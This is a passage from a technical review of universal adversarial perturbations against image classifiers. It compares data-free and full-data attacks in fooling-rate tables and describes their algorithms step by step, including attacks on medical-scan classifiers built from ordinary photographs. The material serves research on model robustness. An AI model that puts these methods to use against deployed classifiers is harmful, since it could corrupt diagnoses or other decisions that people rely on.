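Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to class content, but the crops also differ from plain noise in other ways. Enlarging a crop turns pixel-sized speckle into smoother blobs, which gives it some of the spatial structure that made jigsaws effective. A crop also contains an enlarged piece of a pattern that already produces strong activations, so δ has to override a stronger response than it would with noise. Either difference could help even if the network didn't recognise any class in the crop. The paper gives examples to illustrate the variety of classes, but doesn't count how many the crops cover or test whether covering more raises the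 fooling rate.

The layers that the attacks use offer some indirect evidence that class content matters. TRM-UAP drops many deep layers from its loss because, Liu and colleagues argue, those layers respond to particular objects. PSP-UAP works best with more of the deep layers on three of the five networks. It keeps 65% of the layers on ResNet-152, where TRM-UAP's positive part keeps 30%, and all of them on VGG-16 and VGG-19, where TRM-UAP keeps 80%. Deep layers would be more useful to PSP-UAP if its crops contained patterns that those layers recognise. On GoogLeNet, however, the two attacks keep almost the same share of layers.

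### Do the images need to cover many classes?

If covering the classes were essential, an attack computed on photographs of just one class should do badly on the other 999. The quilt experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which used the cosine loss, gives the cost on each network:

| Network | Photographs from all classes | Photographs of quilts only | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.5% | 93.2% | 3.3 |
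| GoogLeNet | 90.5% | 85.7% | 4.8 |
| VGG-16 | 97.4% | 91.8% | 5.6 |
| VGG-19 | 96.4% | 90.8% | 5.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 90.2% | 77.6% | 12.6 |

Zhang and colleagues call the gap "marginal", which is fair for AlexNet but not for ResNet-152, where the share of images that kept their labels more than doubled, from 9.8% to 22.4%. On VGG-16 the share tripled, though only from 2.6% to 8.2%.

Quilts are also a favourable choice of class, because they resemble jigsaws. Photographs of a spaniel on a lawn might cover the network's features less well, and Zhang and colleagues don't report fooling rates for the other single classes they tried.

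Even so, the result is strong evidence against the idea that an attack needs examples of every class. On all five networks, real photographs of one class gave fooling rates 4 to 20 points higher than synthetic images of 1,000 classes did in 2018. Some of that margin comes from the better loss function, but the loss function is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit from covering the other 999 classes. The result also fits the finding in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that images act like noise to a universal perturbation.

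Class content seems to matter most on ResNet-152. Restricting the photographs to quilts lowered the success rate by 12.6 points on this network and by an average of 4.8 on the other four. ResNet-152 was also where class impressions had their largest advantage over range-prior noise, and where PSP-UAP had its largest advantage over jigsaws, at 20 points. The last two comparisons also change the objective, but their results are consistent with the first. Perhaps more of ResNet-152's response depends on features specific to certain objects, which noise and coloured blocks don't activate. Attacks can also improve on this network without class content. IntriUAP, Yan and Tian's attack on the most sensitive direction of each layer, reached 65.5% with background noise alone, about 5 points more than class impressions.

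### Do synthesised images fit one network too closely?

Lee and colleagues argue that images optimised against a surrogate network's output overfit that network, meaning that they contain patterns that only this network associates with the class. A perturbation computed on such images would then transfer poorly to other networks. Lee and colleagues raise this objection to class impressions and to the data-free version of AT-UAP, an attack designed to work with or without training data (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022, *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example*).

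*Patch Rebirth* gives some support from a different field, model compression. It finds that reconstructing images from a vision transformer can overfit to class-specific features and suppress information that classes have in common. The same weakness would matter to an attacker, since a universal perturbation has to work on images of every class.

In a white-box attack, however, fitting the surrogate too closely should do less harm, because the surrogate is also the target. AT-UAP's data-free version averages 88% in such attacks, only 2 points below PSP-UAP. Overfitting alone also doesn't explain the weaker results of class impressions. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* reports that perturbations computed from class impressions transferred to other networks slightly better on average than those of the 2016 attack, which used real photographs.

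## How far do a few real images, or images from another source, go?

An attacker who can find real photographs does not need to synthesise them. With a suitable attack, 32 images from the training set are enough to change over 90% of the labels a network assigns. Photographs from an unrelated source can work nearly as well, at least against models trained on everyday photographs.

### A few dozen training images

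Early attacks needed far more images. The 2016 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had a fooling rate of 78.9% on GoogLeNet with 10,000 training images, but only slightly above 30% with 500, or one image for every two classes. Mopuri and Garg reran the attack on three networks with 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 images, and the fooling rate rose with each increase on all three.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues got much better results from 64 images or fewer. They used the cosine loss and altered the images at random during the optimisation, a technique called augmentation. The table compares their results with those of earlier attacks that used small samples.

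| Attack | Training images | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors (Khrulkov and Oseledets) | 64 | 52.0% | 60.0% | 44.0% |
| GD-UAP | 49 | 72.8% | 67.6% | 56.4% |
| PD-UA | 49 | 70.6% | 73.3% | 65.8% |
| Cosine loss with augmentation | 64 | 96.0% | 94.9% | 91.8% |
| Cosine loss with augmentation | 32 | 93.5% | 93.5% | 91.8% |

The cosine attack's rate on each VGG network was about 1.5 points lower with only 64 training photographs than with an ample supply. It was still higher than with jigsaw images, by 6.5 points on VGG-16 and 8 on VGG-19. Over-firing seems to benefit less from a small sample. On VGG-19, GD-UAP's rate with 49 photographs was only 3 points above its 2018 rate with range-prior noise.

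### Overfitting to the sample

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness of earlier attacks to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation works on the images used to compute it but not on others. In the linear approximation, δ flips the label of image j when wⱼ·δ ≥ mⱼ, where wⱼ contains the image's influences and mⱼ is its lead. A sample of 64 images gives 64 such conditions, but the attacker can choose 150,528 numbers, so many perturbations could meet all 64 and still have little effect on a new image.

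A simplified model shows why a larger sample helps. Suppose that each wⱼ is the sum of a direction c that all images share and a direction uⱼ that is peculiar to image j. The uⱼ all have the same length and are at right angles to each other and to c. An attack that adds up the directions for n images gets

w₁ + … + wₙ = n·c + (u₁ + … + uₙ).

The shared part has length n‖c‖, but the rest has length only √n‖u‖, because its pieces point in different directions. If c is a tenth as long as each uⱼ, the shared part is 0.8 times as long as the rest for 64 images, 2.2 times for 500 and 10 times for 10,000. Only the shared part affects new images, so an attacker with a small sample wastes much of the perturbation budget.

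Augmentation turns each photograph into many slightly different ones. Zhang and colleagues rotated the images by up to 5 degrees, cropped them, and flipped them horizontally or vertically. Each copy has a somewhat different uⱼ, so the parts peculiar to one image make up a smaller share of the total. The copies still resemble each other, so they help less than the same number of new photographs would.

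Such heavy cropping often leaves the main object unrecognisable. An attack that relied on the dataset's labels might then push a patch of lawn away from "spaniel", even though the network never classified the patch as a spaniel. The cosine loss avoids this problem because it needs no labels, and an attack that used the network's own prediction for each crop would avoid it too.

The comparison doesn't include the cosine attack without augmentation, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the altered images rather than the loss.

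### Varying the network as well as the images

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, describe DM-UAP, an attack that changes both the network and the images, whereas AT-UAP changes only the images. Before each update to δ, DM-UAP slightly changes the weights, and then the images, to make the network more confident about the current batch. It computes the update on this combination, which is harder to attack, then returns to the original weights and images for the next batch. The permitted changes start small and grow during the run.

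The 2025 paper compares six attacks, each with 10,000 training images and with 500:

| Attack | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | Average of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 attack (rerun) | 55.0% → 15.9% | 57.4% → 18.0% | 69.4% → 27.1% |
| GAP, which trains a generator | 80.2% → 33.3% | 73.8% → 46.7% | 81.9% → 56.5% |
| SPGD, a plain gradient attack | 86.1% → 55.4% | 90.3% → 18.9% | 91.7% → 60.4% |
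| SGA, which pools gradients from small batches | 88.5% → 68.1% | 92.9% → 43.0% | 94.5% → 77.9% |
| AT-UAP | 92.6% → 80.6% | 92.1% → 80.5% | 94.7% → 86.6% |
| DM-UAP | 93.3% → 88.1% | 92.9% → 83.9% | 95.9% → 92.3% |

The choice of attack matters much more when images are scarce. SPGD's average fooling rate is 4 points below DM-UAP's with 10,000 images and 32 points below with 500. The network matters too. On AlexNet, every attack except the 2016 one kept a fooling rate of at least 84% with 500 images. The rerun of the 2016 attack reached only 55.0% on GoogLeNet even with 10,000 images, compared with the original 78.9%, so its 15.9% with 500 images probably understates what the algorithm can do.

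Overfitting may not explain all of these losses, because the attacks also made fewer updates with 500 images. The paper used 20 passes through the images in batches of 125, which gives 1,600 updates with 10,000 images but 80 with 500. Stopping too early could therefore explain part of SPGD's fall from 90.3% to 18.9% on ResNet-152. Running it for 400 passes over the 500 images would equalise the number of updates and show how much overfitting remained.

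Weng and colleagues found far less dependence on sample size. They attacked ResNet-50 with a loss that lowers the network's confidence in its original label, and achieved a high fooling rate with only 100 training images. Their program rescales the perturbation to the full budget after every update, so even a short run uses the whole budget. This may be why a small sample weakened their attack so much less than it weakened SPGD, though ResNet-50 is also smaller than ResNet-152.

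### Photographs from another source

A proxy dataset can be as large as the attacker likes, but its images may differ from the ones the model trained on. In 2017, Mopuri and Garg tested this by running the 2016 algorithm against ImageNet models using images from Places-205, a collection of photographs of 205 kinds of scene, and against Places-205 models using ImageNet images. Mopuri and colleagues republished the results in 2018 alongside those for over-firing with range-prior noise, and specified that the tests used 10,000 images in each direction.

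| Target model | Images given to the 2016 attack | 2016 attack | Over-firing, no data (2017) | Over-firing, range prior (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, trained on ImageNet | Places-205 | 73.09% | 80.92% | 87.02% |
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | Places-205 | 28.17% | 56.44% | 71.44% |
| CaffeNet, trained on Places-205 | ImageNet | 77.21% | 87.61% | 88.61% |
| GoogLeNet, trained on Places-205 | ImageNet | 52.53% | 78.08% | 83.37% |

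When the 2016 attack used scene photographs instead of training images, its fooling rate on the ImageNet version of GoogLeNet fell by about 51 points. The 10,000 scene photographs worked no better than 500 training images. On CaffeNet, the fooling rate fell by only 20 points. For the Places-205 models, the comparison doesn't include the attack's fooling rate with Places-205 images, so the size of the drop is unknown.

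Mopuri and colleagues concluded that data-dependent objectives are ineffective without samples from the target distribution. But their comparison changes both the objective and the input. The over-firing attack computed its perturbations without photographs from the other dataset, so the experiment can't show whether it would have done better with them.

### The wrong images or the wrong loss?

Separating the two explanations requires changing the images while keeping the loss the same. Weng and colleagues did this in 2023 with 20,000 images from ImageNet or COCO. The table gives average fooling rates on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 for perturbations they optimised directly.

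| Loss | What it rewards | ImageNet images | COCO images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Logits unlike the original ones | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Cross-entropy | Low confidence in the original label | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Relative cross-entropy | A large fall in the original label's logit relative to the others | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| Over-firing | Large activations | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Least likely class | High confidence in the class that was least likely at first | 87.9% | 85.4% |
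| Margin | Another class ahead of the original one, up to a set lead | 88.3% | 77.5% |

Five of the six loss functions did almost as well with COCO as with ImageNet. The margin loss did worse with COCO, by almost 11 points on average and by 14 on ResNet-50. This loss stops improving once another class leads by enough, and the 2016 algorithm similarly skips an image once its label has changed. A perturbation that barely moves COCO photographs across a decision boundary may not move ImageNet photographs across one. This could explain both results, although one loss function is weak evidence for a general rule.

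*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) reports a white-box attack on GoogLeNet, which had the largest known drop in 2018 and which Weng and colleagues didn't attack in this way. The attack is targeted, meaning it tries to move every image into one class chosen in advance, such as "sea lion". Perturbations computed on ImageNet images changed 77.7% of labels, and those computed on Places365, a successor to Places-205, changed 76.4%. They moved 59.9% and 60.0% of images into the chosen class, respectively.

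Using scene photographs evidently does not make GoogLeNet much harder to attack. The drop in 2018 came mainly from how the older algorithm used them. Unfamiliar images may hinder a targeted attack less than other attacks, because a targeted attack pushes all images towards the same class, whichever boundaries they are near. The choice of images still matters somewhat, since plain white images and Gaussian noise gave worse results than photographs.

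The 2020 paper nevertheless states that an untargeted attack, which accepts any change of label, has to use the original training data. Its untargeted loss requires the true label of each image, and a COCO photograph has no ImageNet label. Weng and colleagues used the network's own predictions instead. For most losses, their results contradict the 2020 paper's claim, but that paper used a margin loss, the kind whose performance dropped most with the switch to COCO.

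### Is an attacker without any images realistic?

Attackers often can't get a model's training data, as Mopuri and Garg argue in motivating data-free attacks, but they may still have other images. Even GD-UAP needs 1,000 unrelated photographs for its stopping rule, and an attacker who has those could also compute the perturbation on them. With COCO photographs, the over-firing attack by Weng and colleagues reached 95.7% on VGG-16, compared with 63.1% for range-prior noise in 2018. The set-ups differ, but an attacker with the weights of an ordinary photo classifier has little reason to do without photographs.

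Some models work on images unlike anything in a public photo collection, such as medical scans. Hospitals may share a trained model to avoid sharing patients' scans, so an attacker could have the model's weights but no scans.

In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) attacked classifiers of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays with perturbations computed on 100,000 ordinary photographs from either ImageNet or Open Images, another public collection. They set the perturbation budget as a percentage of the size of an average image, so their fooling rates aren't comparable with those above. On the network Inception V3, these perturbations changed about 80% of labels for skin lesions, 40% to 60% for retinal scans and 50% for X-rays. Perturbations computed on medical images changed more labels.

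These classifiers had first trained on ImageNet, however, and engineers had then adjusted them with medical images. ImageNet was therefore part of their training data. Open Images was not, and it worked about as well on skin lesions and X-rays, but a model that had never trained on photographs would be a fairer test. Minagi and colleagues trained such models from scratch and attacked them with twice the budget:

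| Images used to compute the perturbation | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training images | 92.7% | 74.5% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 50.0% | 75.3% | 22.2% |
| None (random perturbation) | 7.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% |

For skin lesions and X-rays, attacks that used photographs were only about half as effective as those that used medical images, but for retinal scans they were just as effective. Retinal scans look no more like photographs than X-rays do, so visual similarity to photographs is a poor guide to whether the attack will work.

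Some of the difficulty comes from how a medical model labels photographs. The X-ray classifiers pretrained on ImageNet labelled about 80% of photographs "pneumonia". The easiest way to change most of those labels is to push everything towards "normal", but only half of the X-rays in the test set showed pneumonia, so the fooling rate levelled off at about 50%. In targeted attacks, photographs worked well for pushing X-rays towards "normal" but much less well for pushing them towards "pneumonia", because most photographs already had that label, leaving few for the algorithm to change.

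Minagi and colleagues suggest balancing the labels that the model gives to the photographs, which an attacker with the weights could easily do. They also used algorithms similar to the 2016 one, which performed poorly with unfamiliar images on GoogLeNet. A better loss might therefore narrow the gap, but they didn't test one.

An attacker may not have to rely on ordinary photographs. Minagi and colleagues made their medical data public, and the cosine attack needed only a few dozen suitable images on ImageNet networks. If the same is true of medical models, a handful of published X-rays might be more useful than 100,000 photographs. An attacker is most likely to lack suitable images when the model was trained on secret or proprietary material, such as scans of an unreleased component, and nothing similar is public. Even then, the attacker could try ordinary photographs. Perturbations made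 from them changed 22.2% of labels on the X-ray model trained from scratch, compared with 0.4% for a random perturbation.

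## How large is the remaining gap to attacks that use the full training data?

On five standard ImageNet networks, the strongest attack that uses no training images changes an average of 89.95% of labels, and the strongest that uses them changes 95.9%. The gap is about 6 percentage points, down from 13 in 2018. This estimate is rough because the two attacks differ in more than their data, and published rates for the same attack can differ by more than 6 points between papers.

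### How the full-data attacks work

The 2016 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues builds its perturbation v out of many small pushes. It starts with v = 0 and goes through the training images one at a time:

1. Add v to the image and check the label. If the label has changed, go on to the next image.
2. If not, find the shortest extra push r that changes it.
3. Add r to v, and clip v to the budget.
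4. After a full pass, measure the fooling rate on the same images. Stop if it exceeds a chosen target, and otherwise start another pass.

For the second step, the attack uses DeepFool, which treats the network as linear near the image, takes the shortest step to a class boundary, and repeats this until the predicted label changes.

An invented example with two pixels shows why one pass isn't enough. Image A changes label once v raises the first pixel by 6, and image B changes label once v raises the second pixel by 4 more than the first. The push for A gives v = (6, 0). The shortest push for B then lowers the first pixel by 5 and raises the second by 5, giving (1, 5), which no longer works on A. The second pass ends at (3.5, 7.5), and later passes approach (6, 10), which works on both images.

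The attack was limited mainly by its search rather than by the number of images. On VGG-16, it changed the labels of 78.5% of the 10,000 images it was computed on and 78.3% of new images. The difference was under 2 percentage points on all six networks, so more images would have helped little.

Clipping may be part of the problem. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited the perturbation's length to 2,000 instead of limiting each entry to 10, the fooling rate on VGG-16 rose to 90.3%. A perturbation with every entry at 10 or −10 has a length of about 3,900. The more successful perturbation was at most about half that long, although single entries could exceed 10. DeepFool looks for the shortest push, and clipping the entries one by one can make that push less effective.

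Later attacks optimise the perturbation directly. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, describe the standard version, SPGD, which dates from 2020. It draws a batch of images, averages the gradient of a loss over them, and moves every entry of the perturbation by one unit in the direction that raises the loss:

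δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(average gradient) ), with α = 1 on the 0 to 255 scale.

The loss for each image is −log p, capped at 9, where p is the network's confidence in the image's original label. An image reaches the cap when p falls to about 0.01%, and then stops influencing the updates. Without a cap, a few images with very large losses could dominate the average. Unlike the 2016 algorithm, SPGD keeps lowering p after the label has changed, which builds up a margin.

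The sign function makes each step simple but discards the size of the gradient. Liu, Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with two successive gradients. One entry of the perturbation has gradients of −0.01 and 1.00. Their signs cancel, so the entry ends up where it started, even though the gradients sum to 0.99, which is a strong reason to raise it. Another entry has gradients of 0.10 and 0.02, which sum to only 0.12, yet it moves two units.

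Larger batches give steadier gradients and need fewer sign steps, but Liu, Zhong and colleagues found that very large batches produce perturbations that work less well on new images and other networks. Their attack, SGA-UAP, tries to get the benefits of both. For VGG-16, each update goes as follows:

1. Take 250 training images, and make a trial copy of the perturbation.
2. Draw 10 of the images, compute the gradient at the trial copy, and add it to a running total. Then move the trial copy one step.
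3. Repeat the second step 100 times, so that each image gets used about four times.
4. Discard the trial copy, and move the real perturbation one step in the direction of the sign of the total.

In the example above, adding before taking the sign gives 0.99 for the first entry, which now moves up as it should.

SGA-UAP computes more gradients than SPGD, which might have explained its advantage. To test this, Liu, Zhong and colleagues ran a version that keeps the trial copy instead of discarding it, so it computes as many gradients as SGA-UAP but doesn't pool them. Its fooling rate, averaged over five networks, was clearly lower than SGA-UAP's.

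Pooling matters less in white-box attacks with plenty of images. The rates that Liu, Zhong and colleagues report average 92.8% for SPGD and 95.3% for SGA-UAP. Adding momentum, a standard technique that carries part of each update into the next, raises these averages to 95.2% and 95.9%. DM-UAP, the 2025 attack that varies the network as well as the images, also averages 95.9%.

These attacks use only 10,000 images, but calling them full-data attacks is reasonable because Liu, Zhong and colleagues found that adding images beyond a certain number no longer raised the fooling rate.

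### White-box rates from 2016 to 2025

The table combines rates from the original papers with rates from later researchers' reruns. All the results use a budget of 10. The earliest papers tested CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet, and later papers list those results under AlexNet.

| Attack | Year | Data used | AlexNet or CaffeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
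| GD-UAP | 2018 | None, except unrelated photographs for stopping | 84.88% | 45.47% | 40.68% | 29.78% | 58.62% | 51.89% |
| GD-UAP, range prior | 2018 | Pixel statistics, and the same photographs | 87.02% | 63.08% | 64.67% | 37.3% | 71.44% | 64.70% |
| Class impressions | 2018 | Class structure | 89.04% | 71.59% | 72.84% | 60.72% | 75.28% | 73.89% |
| Cosine loss, jigsaws | 2021 | Artificial images | 91.07% | 89.48% | 86.81% | 65.35% | 87.57% | 84.06% |
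| AT-UAP, data-free | 2022 | Noise altered by an adversarial attack | 96.66% | 94.50% | 92.85% | 73.15% | 82.60% | 87.95% |
| GD-UAP, rerun | 2023 | Probably artificial images | 85.24% | 90.01% | 87.34% | 45.96% | 45.87% | 70.88% |
| TRM-UAP | 2023 | Artificial images, and a substitute dataset for stopping | 93.53% | 94.30% | 91.35% | 67.46% | 85.32% | 86.39% |
| IntriUAP | 2025 | Pixel statistics | 91.60% | 93.40% | 92.14% | 65.47% | 60.42% | 80.61% |
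| PSP-UAP | 2025 | Noise and crops of the perturbation, with 1,000 training images for tuning | 91.77% | 96.26% | 94.65% | 85.65% | 81.43% | 89.95% |
| 2016 attack | 2016 | 10,000 training images | 93.3% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% | 78.9% | 82.46% |
| NAG, which trains a generator | 2018 | Training images | 96.44% | 77.57% | 83.78% | 87.24% | 90.37% | 87.08% |
| SPGD, rerun | 2023 | 10,000 training images | 95.97% | 93.45% | 92.94% | 90.75% | 90.70% | 92.76% |
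| Cosine loss | 2021 | Training images | 96.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 90.5% | 94.20% |
| AT-UAP | 2022 | Training images | 97.01% | 97.51% | 97.56% | 91.52% | 90.82% | 94.88% |
| SGA-UAP with momentum | 2023 | 10,000 training images | 97.43% | 98.36% | 97.69% | 94.04% | 92.12% | 95.93% |

Wang, Khosravy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, describe an evolutionary attack, which searches for a perturbation without using gradients. They report that on ImageNet it produces smaller and more effective perturbations than earlier evolutionary attacks. This comparison differs from the one in the table, where nearly all the attacks use gradients.

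The gap between PSP-UAP and SGA-UAP averages 6 points but varies widely between networks. The next table shows this gap alongside three comparisons in which the attack is the same, or nearly the same, but the images differ. One of these compares class impressions with NAG. According to Chaubey and colleagues, both train a generator with very similar losses, but NAG uses real images.

| Gap in percentage points | AlexNet or CaffeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Average |
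|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSP-UAP to SGA-UAP | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 6.0 |
| Cosine loss, jigsaws to training images | 5.4 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 24.9 | 2.9 | 10.1 |
| AT-UAP, data-free to training images | 0.4 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Generator, class impressions to training images | 7.4 | 6.0 | 10.9 | 26.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 |

In all three comparisons of the same attack with and without real images, real images help most on ResNet-152, where they add 18 to 27 points. PSP-UAP recovers most of that gain without using real images in its updates, and trails SGA-UAP there by 8.4 points. PSP-UAP trails SGA-UAP most on GoogLeNet, where jigsaws with the cosine loss come within 5 points of SGA-UAP.

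The same-attack comparisons better estimate how much the images contribute to a particular method. An attacker deciding whether to obtain training images would care more about the best attack available with and without them. Someone with no images could use AT-UAP on AlexNet, jigsaws on GoogLeNet and PSP-UAP on the other three networks. The rates for these attacks average 92.2%, only 3.8 points below SGA-UAP. The attacker would need some photographs to find out which attack works best on each network, but unrelated photographs would probably be enough.

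A small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference in how many images keep their labels. PSP-UAP leaves 10% of labels unchanged on average, compared with 4% for SGA-UAP. On VGG-16, the gap is only 2.1 points, but PSP-UAP leaves more than twice as many labels unchanged as SGA-UAP.

### Why rates from different papers don't subtract cleanly

Published rates for the same attack can differ a lot depending on who ran the experiment. With 10,000 training images, the 2016 attack averages 82.5% in the original paper, 79.0% in the rerun by Liu, Zhong and colleagues, and 69.4% in the 2025 rerun for the DM-UAP paper. This 13-point range is more than twice the gap between PSP-UAP and SGA-UAP. The switch from CaffeNet to AlexNet explains some of the difference, but the rate on GoogLeNet also fell, from 78.9% in the original paper to 74.5% and then 55.0% in the reruns.

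Liu, Zhong and colleagues use the originally reported rates to compare white-box attacks, but rates from their own reruns to test transfer. The same paper therefore gives two white-box rates for the 2016 attack on ResNet-152, 84.0% and 79.4%.

PSP-UAP and SGA-UAP also have different objectives, with PSP-UAP maximising activations and SGA-UAP lowering the network's confidence in its original label. When Weng and colleagues used the same ImageNet photographs with both kinds of loss, the activation-maximising loss averaged 90.0% and the two cross-entropy losses averaged 94.2%. If that difference carried over, the objective alone would account for about 4 points of the 6-point gap. Running PSP-UAP's objective on real training images would test this directly.

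PSP-UAP's tuning on ImageNet images is a smaller concern. When Lee and colleagues used one temperature for all five networks, the attack's white-box average fell by less than half a point, to 89.5%. But they also chose the share of layers separately for each network, and they don't report results for a single share. SGA-UAP's batch sizes also vary by network, so the full-data side of the comparison involves some tuning too.

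For GD-UAP on VGG-16, Mopuri and colleagues reported a rate of 63.08% with the range prior in 2018, but Lee and colleagues' 2025 comparison lists 90.01%. The higher figure comes from Liu, Feng and colleagues' 2023 rerun of GD-UAP in TRM-UAP's set-up. All five of Lee and colleagues' GD-UAP rates match the rerun's to two decimal places, so their table does not independently confirm the rerun.

Neither paper isolates the cause. The threshold for halving a saturated perturbation can't be responsible, because it is 0.001% in both set-ups. Artificial images probably helped on VGG-16, where switching from Gaussian noise to jigsaws raised the rate by 13 points in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. But the inputs can't be the whole explanation, because GD-UAP's rate on GoogLeNet fell from 71.44% to 45.87% in the rerun, even though the same switch raised the rate on that network by 39 points.

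On GoogLeNet, the choice of layers looks like a better explanation. Without its negative part, TRM-UAP is essentially GD-UAP restricted to the early layers. Removing that part lowered TRM-UAP's results by roughly 8 to 18 points, which would leave it at about 67% to 77% on GoogLeNet, far above the 45.87% for GD-UAP with all its layers. Over-firing the deep layers apparently did a lot of harm in this set-up. In 2018, Mopuri and colleagues measured GoogLeNet's activations mainly at the ends of its blocks, and the rerun may have handled them differently. Different trained copies of the networks could also have contributed.

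The rerun's misprinted average of 64.65% may be left over from an earlier version of the table, since the 2018 range-prior rates average 64.70%.

PSP-UAP's apparent progress depends on the baseline. It gains 33 points on VGG-16 and 10 on GoogLeNet over the 2018 rates for GD-UAP with the range prior, but 6 points on VGG-16 and 36 on GoogLeNet over the rerun.

### Do no-data rates show a model's real weakness?

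One argument for no-data attacks is that they measure a model's weakness better than full-data attacks do. Mopuri and colleagues come close to this view when they write that black-box attacks "reveal the true susceptibility of the models", while white-box attacks give "an upper bound on the achievable fooling". But their black-box attacker also lacks the target network, so their claim isn't only about data. Applied to data alone, the argument would be that a no-data fooling rate reflects only the model's weakness, without the added effect of the attacker's knowledge that a full-data rate includes.

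Mopuri and Garg offer some support for this, since they take the 2016 attack's need for many training images as a sign that its perturbations are strongly tied to the training data. But the attack's nearly equal success rates on old and new images show that they weren't tied to the particular images in the sample. Later attacks with better losses worked almost as well on COCO photographs, so much of the dependence came from the 2016 algorithm.

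The larger problem is that a fooling rate is only a lower bound on a model's weakness. A perturbation that changes 98% of labels proves the model is at least that fragile at that perturbation budget. A rate of 45% may mean the model is fairly robust, or just that the search for a perturbation was poor. For VGG-16, the search was poor, since the rate without training images rose from 45.47% in 2018 to 96.26% in 2025. The copies of the network may have differed somewhat, but the 2018 figure still greatly understated its weakness.

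White-box rates haven't been upper bounds. PSP-UAP doesn't compute its perturbation on training images, yet it beats the rates originally reported for the 2016 attack on four of the five networks, by 18 points on VGG-16.

Recent full-data attacks also have more consistent fooling rates. The cosine attack, AT-UAP and SGA-UAP differ by less than 4 points on every network when they use training images. Attacks from 2021 onwards that use no training images differ by up to 20 points on ResNet-152 and 27 on GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet was the second-easiest of the five networks to fool with GD-UAP in 2018 and the hardest with PSP-UAP in 2025. A measure of the model itself shouldn't depend so heavily on the attack. Older full-data attacks had this problem too, since the VGG networks were harder to fool than ResNet-152 with the 2016 attack but easier with SGA-UAP.

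No-data rates are more useful for estimating what an attacker without images can do at a given time, but they can go out of date quickly. On ResNet-152, the table's best attack without training images reached 61% in 2018, 73% in 2022 and 86% in 2025.

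## Does knowledge of the data matter when the model is hidden?

When a model's weights are hidden, an attacker usually has to compute the perturbation on a surrogate model. Training images help less in these transfer attacks than in white-box attacks. In 2025, PSP-UAP, which uses no training images, transferred better on average than the full-data attack SGA-UAP. This was probably for reasons other than the missing data.

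### How a perturbation can fit its surrogate too closely

Attacks transfer when two networks share some weak spots. In the linear approximation, suppose that for a given image the surrogate's influences are wₛ = c + uₛ and the target's are wₜ = c + uₜ, where c is the part they share. If c has length 3, uₛ and uₜ each have length 4, and all three are perpendicular to each other, then wₛ and wₜ both have length 5.

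A perturbation of length 1 along wₛ does the most damage to the surrogate, reducing its lead by 5, but it reduces the target's lead by only 9/5 = 1.8. A perturbation of the same length along c reduces both leads by 3. An attacker who optimizes fully against the surrogate therefore loses some of the attack's effect on the target.

Training images could help or hinder the search. The target will be used on similar photographs, so they may help the attacker find weaknesses that the surrogate and target share. But a search that repeatedly changes the surrogate's labels on those photographs may also exploit peculiarities of the surrogate. Attacks without images run a similar risk. Lee and colleagues argue that maximising a surrogate's activations also tends to overfit the attack to that surrogate.

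### Transfer at each level of knowledge

With the range prior, GD-UAP's perturbations had a mean fooling rate of 69.24% on the networks they were computed on and 45.13% on the other networks, well above the 8% to 13% for random noise. The transfer rate depends on the surrogate: perturbations from VGG-F averaged 51% on the other five networks, and those from ResNet-152 only 33%. It also depends on how easily the target is fooled, since the ResNet-152 perturbation had a slightly higher fooling rate on CaffeNet (38.4%) than on ResNet-152 itself (37.3%).

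Mopuri and colleagues also ran a smaller test that varied only the input to the over-firing objective. One target was a hybrid network, whose first layers are fixed mathematical filters instead of learned ones.

| Surrogate and target | No prior | Range prior | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 to ResNet-18 | 35.08% | 39.14% | 43.92% |
| VGG-13 to hybrid network | 28.91% | 30.96% | 33.90% |
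| ResNet-18 to VGG-13 | 37.82% | 44.70% | 60.86% |
| ResNet-18 to hybrid network | 25.30% | 27.82% | 39.36% |
| Mean | 31.8% | 35.7% | 44.5% |

More knowledge of the data improved transfer in every case. On average, the range prior added 4 points, about a third of its white-box gain on the six larger networks, and training images added 13 points. If real images made these perturbations overfit the surrogate, the harm was smaller than the benefit.

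The 2025 comparison by Lee and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. The next table gives the mean fooling rate on the four networks other than the surrogate.

| Surrogate | PSP-UAP, no training images | TRM-UAP, no training images | AT-UAP, no training images | AT-UAP, training images | SGA-UAP, training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 66.5% | 44.3% | 61.3% | 50.2% | 53.2% |
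| VGG-16 | 70.5% | 63.1% | 56.6% | 59.5% | 62.0% |
| VGG-19 | 67.4% | 57.4% | 63.7% | 58.9% | 63.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.7% | 65.4% | 55.4% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 70.1% | 69.6% | 59.6% | 66.3% | 71.8% |
| Mean | 70.4% | 60.0% | 59.3% | 60.4% | 63.9% |

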